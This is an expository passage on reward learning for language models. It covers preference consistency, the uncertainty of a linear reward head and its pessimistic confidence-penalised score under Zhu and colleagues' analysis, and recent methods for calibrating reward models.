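James Dreier's 1996 reply relies only on Maurice's own preferences. We can ask Maurice to imagine staying at home without any cowardice and whether he would prefer that to mountaineering. His ranking is consistent if he would rather stay at home, and inconsistent if he would still choose the mountains. The comparison is hypothetical, since he can never face that choice, but it makes consistency a real requirement again without anyone else deciding what he should care about.

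Filipović objects that Herb can pass the same test, because he can easily have the hypothetical preferences it requires. Mamou objects that reasonable people can fail it. In his example, Mauricette prefers mountaineering to staying at home because she loves skiing, and Rome to mountaineering because she loves the city. But she prefers staying at home to Rome, because she gets homesick there when she knows she could have stayed. Her special comparison involves Rome, so asking about cowardice at home doesn't help. Mamou defends the Humean by arguing that decision theory applies only once the description contains everything the person cares about, and that a separate theory should determine which descriptions are acceptable. Filipović replies that Herb does care about the pairings, so this theory would either accept his descriptions or need an outside standard like Broome's.

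Developers face the same choice in reward learning. They can decide that φ should ignore length, which imposes a standard from outside, or they can learn φ from people's choices, in which case it may pick up whatever happened to sway those people.

A reward model can exactly fit the rankings of the three people who disagree about A, B and C if it also takes the judge's identity as input. Finer distinctions between the responses don't help, because φ already separates them. Fitting each person separately produces three rewards, though, and somebody still has to decide how much each person counts when training one language model for all of them.

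### How uncertain is a linear head?

So far, the model has known exactly what people prefer. With limited data, it also has to extrapolate. Zhu, Jordan and Jiao (2023), in *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons*, analyse the simplest case, in which φ is fixed and the reward is θ·φ(x, y) for unknown weights θ. They measure what n comparisons cover by a matrix:

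Σ = (1/n) Σᵢ (φ(xᵢ, yᵢ) - φ(xᵢ, yᵢ′))(φ(xᵢ, yᵢ) - φ(xᵢ, yᵢ′))ᵀ

It measures how much the two responses in a pair typically differ in each direction of the vector space. Anything they share cancels out.

If θ̂ is the estimate that fits the comparisons best, the cautious score of a response to a single prompt is

θ̂·(φ - v) - f × √((φ - v)ᵀ(Σ + λI)⁻¹(φ - v))

Here v is the vector of a reference response, λ is a small constant that makes the matrix invertible, and f sets the width of the confidence region around θ̂.

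Suppose λ = 0.0001 and the responses in a pair typically differ by 1 unit in clarity and 0.1 in humour, with the two differences uncorrelated. A response 1 unit clearer than the reference loses about f, while one 1 unit funnier loses about 10f. If the paired responses never differed in formality, a response 1 unit more formal than the reference loses 100f, as lava would if the robot recorded it but had never seen any.

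The reference matters here as it did in inverse reward design. Zhu and colleagues give an example with two responses whose vectors are (1, 1) and (1, 0). Comparing them gives information only about the second number. Without a reference, the uncertainty about (1, 1) therefore grows without limit as λ shrinks. Subtracting the reference vector v = (1, 0) cancels the first number, and the uncertainty is then at most 1. As a rule of thumb, they suggest using the most common vector in the data as v.

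Zhu and colleagues prove that, in one problem with only four possible responses, choosing the response with the highest fitted reward loses at least 0.1 on average, however large the number of comparisons, n. The cautious version's loss shrinks in proportion to 1/√n.

Plain fitting can go wrong when an answer is rarely compared with others. Suppose a good, an average and a bad answer have rewards of 1, 0 and -1, and each has its own feature. People compare the good and average answers thousands of times, but the bad and average answers only once. The bad answer has a 27% chance of winning that comparison. If it wins, the best fit raises its reward as far as the limits on the weights allow, possibly well above the good answer's. One comparison adds almost nothing to Σ, so the cautious score still subtracts a large penalty from the bad answer, while the penalty on the good one becomes very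 small.

The analysis also suggests asking next for comparisons between responses whose difference Σ covers worst. It supports the common practice of keeping the trained language model close to its original version, because the comparisons cover the responses of such a model better.

The theoretical value of f is too large to use directly, so developers would have to tune f in practice. Suppose the vectors have 4,096 numbers, and the limits on θ and φ allow rewards between -5 and 5. Even if the unspecified constant in the bound is 1, guaranteeing a typical error of 0.1 in the reward differences takes about nine billion comparisons. Developers also usually train φ along with the head, as Zhu and colleagues note OpenAI did for InstructGPT. The formula then treats the trained φ as given, so it leaves out any uncertainty about φ.

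### Confidence on unfamiliar responses

Tests suggest that trained reward models are often too confident. *Know What You Don't Know* (2025) studied process reward models, which score a partial solution to a maths problem by its chance of leading to the right answer. The models tended to overestimate that chance when a weaker language model was writing the solution, and the errors were worse on harder problems, such as those from the AIME, an American mathematics competition.

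This is partly because the design of these models doesn't account for which language model will finish the solution, so a half-finished proof gets the same score whether a strong or a weak model continues it. Extra training to calibrate the scores brought the average error close to zero. Other calibration methods did poorly on the AIME problems, which were unlike their training data.

Distance from the training data can be a misleading sign of uncertainty. *Pessimism's Paradox* (2026) compared language models trained with DPO under weaker and stronger penalties for departing from a reference model. It measured how far each model's responses were from a reward model's average training vector, and how much an ensemble of reward models disagreed about them, which is a measure of uncertainty. With stronger penalties, the responses were closer to the training average, but the ensemble disagreed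 more. Both trends held at every increase in the penalty. The strength of this evidence depends on the number of penalty levels, since with three levels a perfect ordering in a given direction happens by chance one time in six.

The researchers suggest that the responses had become too similar, in a region where the ensemble disagreed. Another possible reason, based on Zhu and colleagues' formula, is that distance from an average treats all directions alike, but a small step in a direction the comparisons never covered can be more uncertain than a large step in one they covered well.

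Several methods from 2026 try to add uncertainty estimates to reward models. *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (2026) predicts a range of rewards for each response and uses held-out data to adjust the width of the range. Such adjustments normally rely on new responses resembling the held-out ones, but the paper starts from the premise that new responses stop resembling them as training pushes the language model towards unfamiliar responses.

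*From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) subtracts a penalty for atypical responses from the reward, much as Zhu and colleagues do. The researchers trained the penalty only on grade-school maths problems but also applied it to harder maths and unrelated reasoning tasks. This is a demanding test because responses that are atypical in grade-school maths may be normal elsewhere. *RewardUQ* (2026) provides a common framework for comparing such methods and notes that the theory of where a reward model's uncertainty comes from is still underdeveloped.

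*Calibrated Decision Rewards* cites evidence that language-model judges are overconfident when developers read confidence directly from the probabilities the judges give each option. Its method trains a judge to give calibrated probabilities and uses those as the reward. But even a calibrated judge will give an answer of two tablets and an answer of ten the same probability of being right if its internal representation doesn't separate them.
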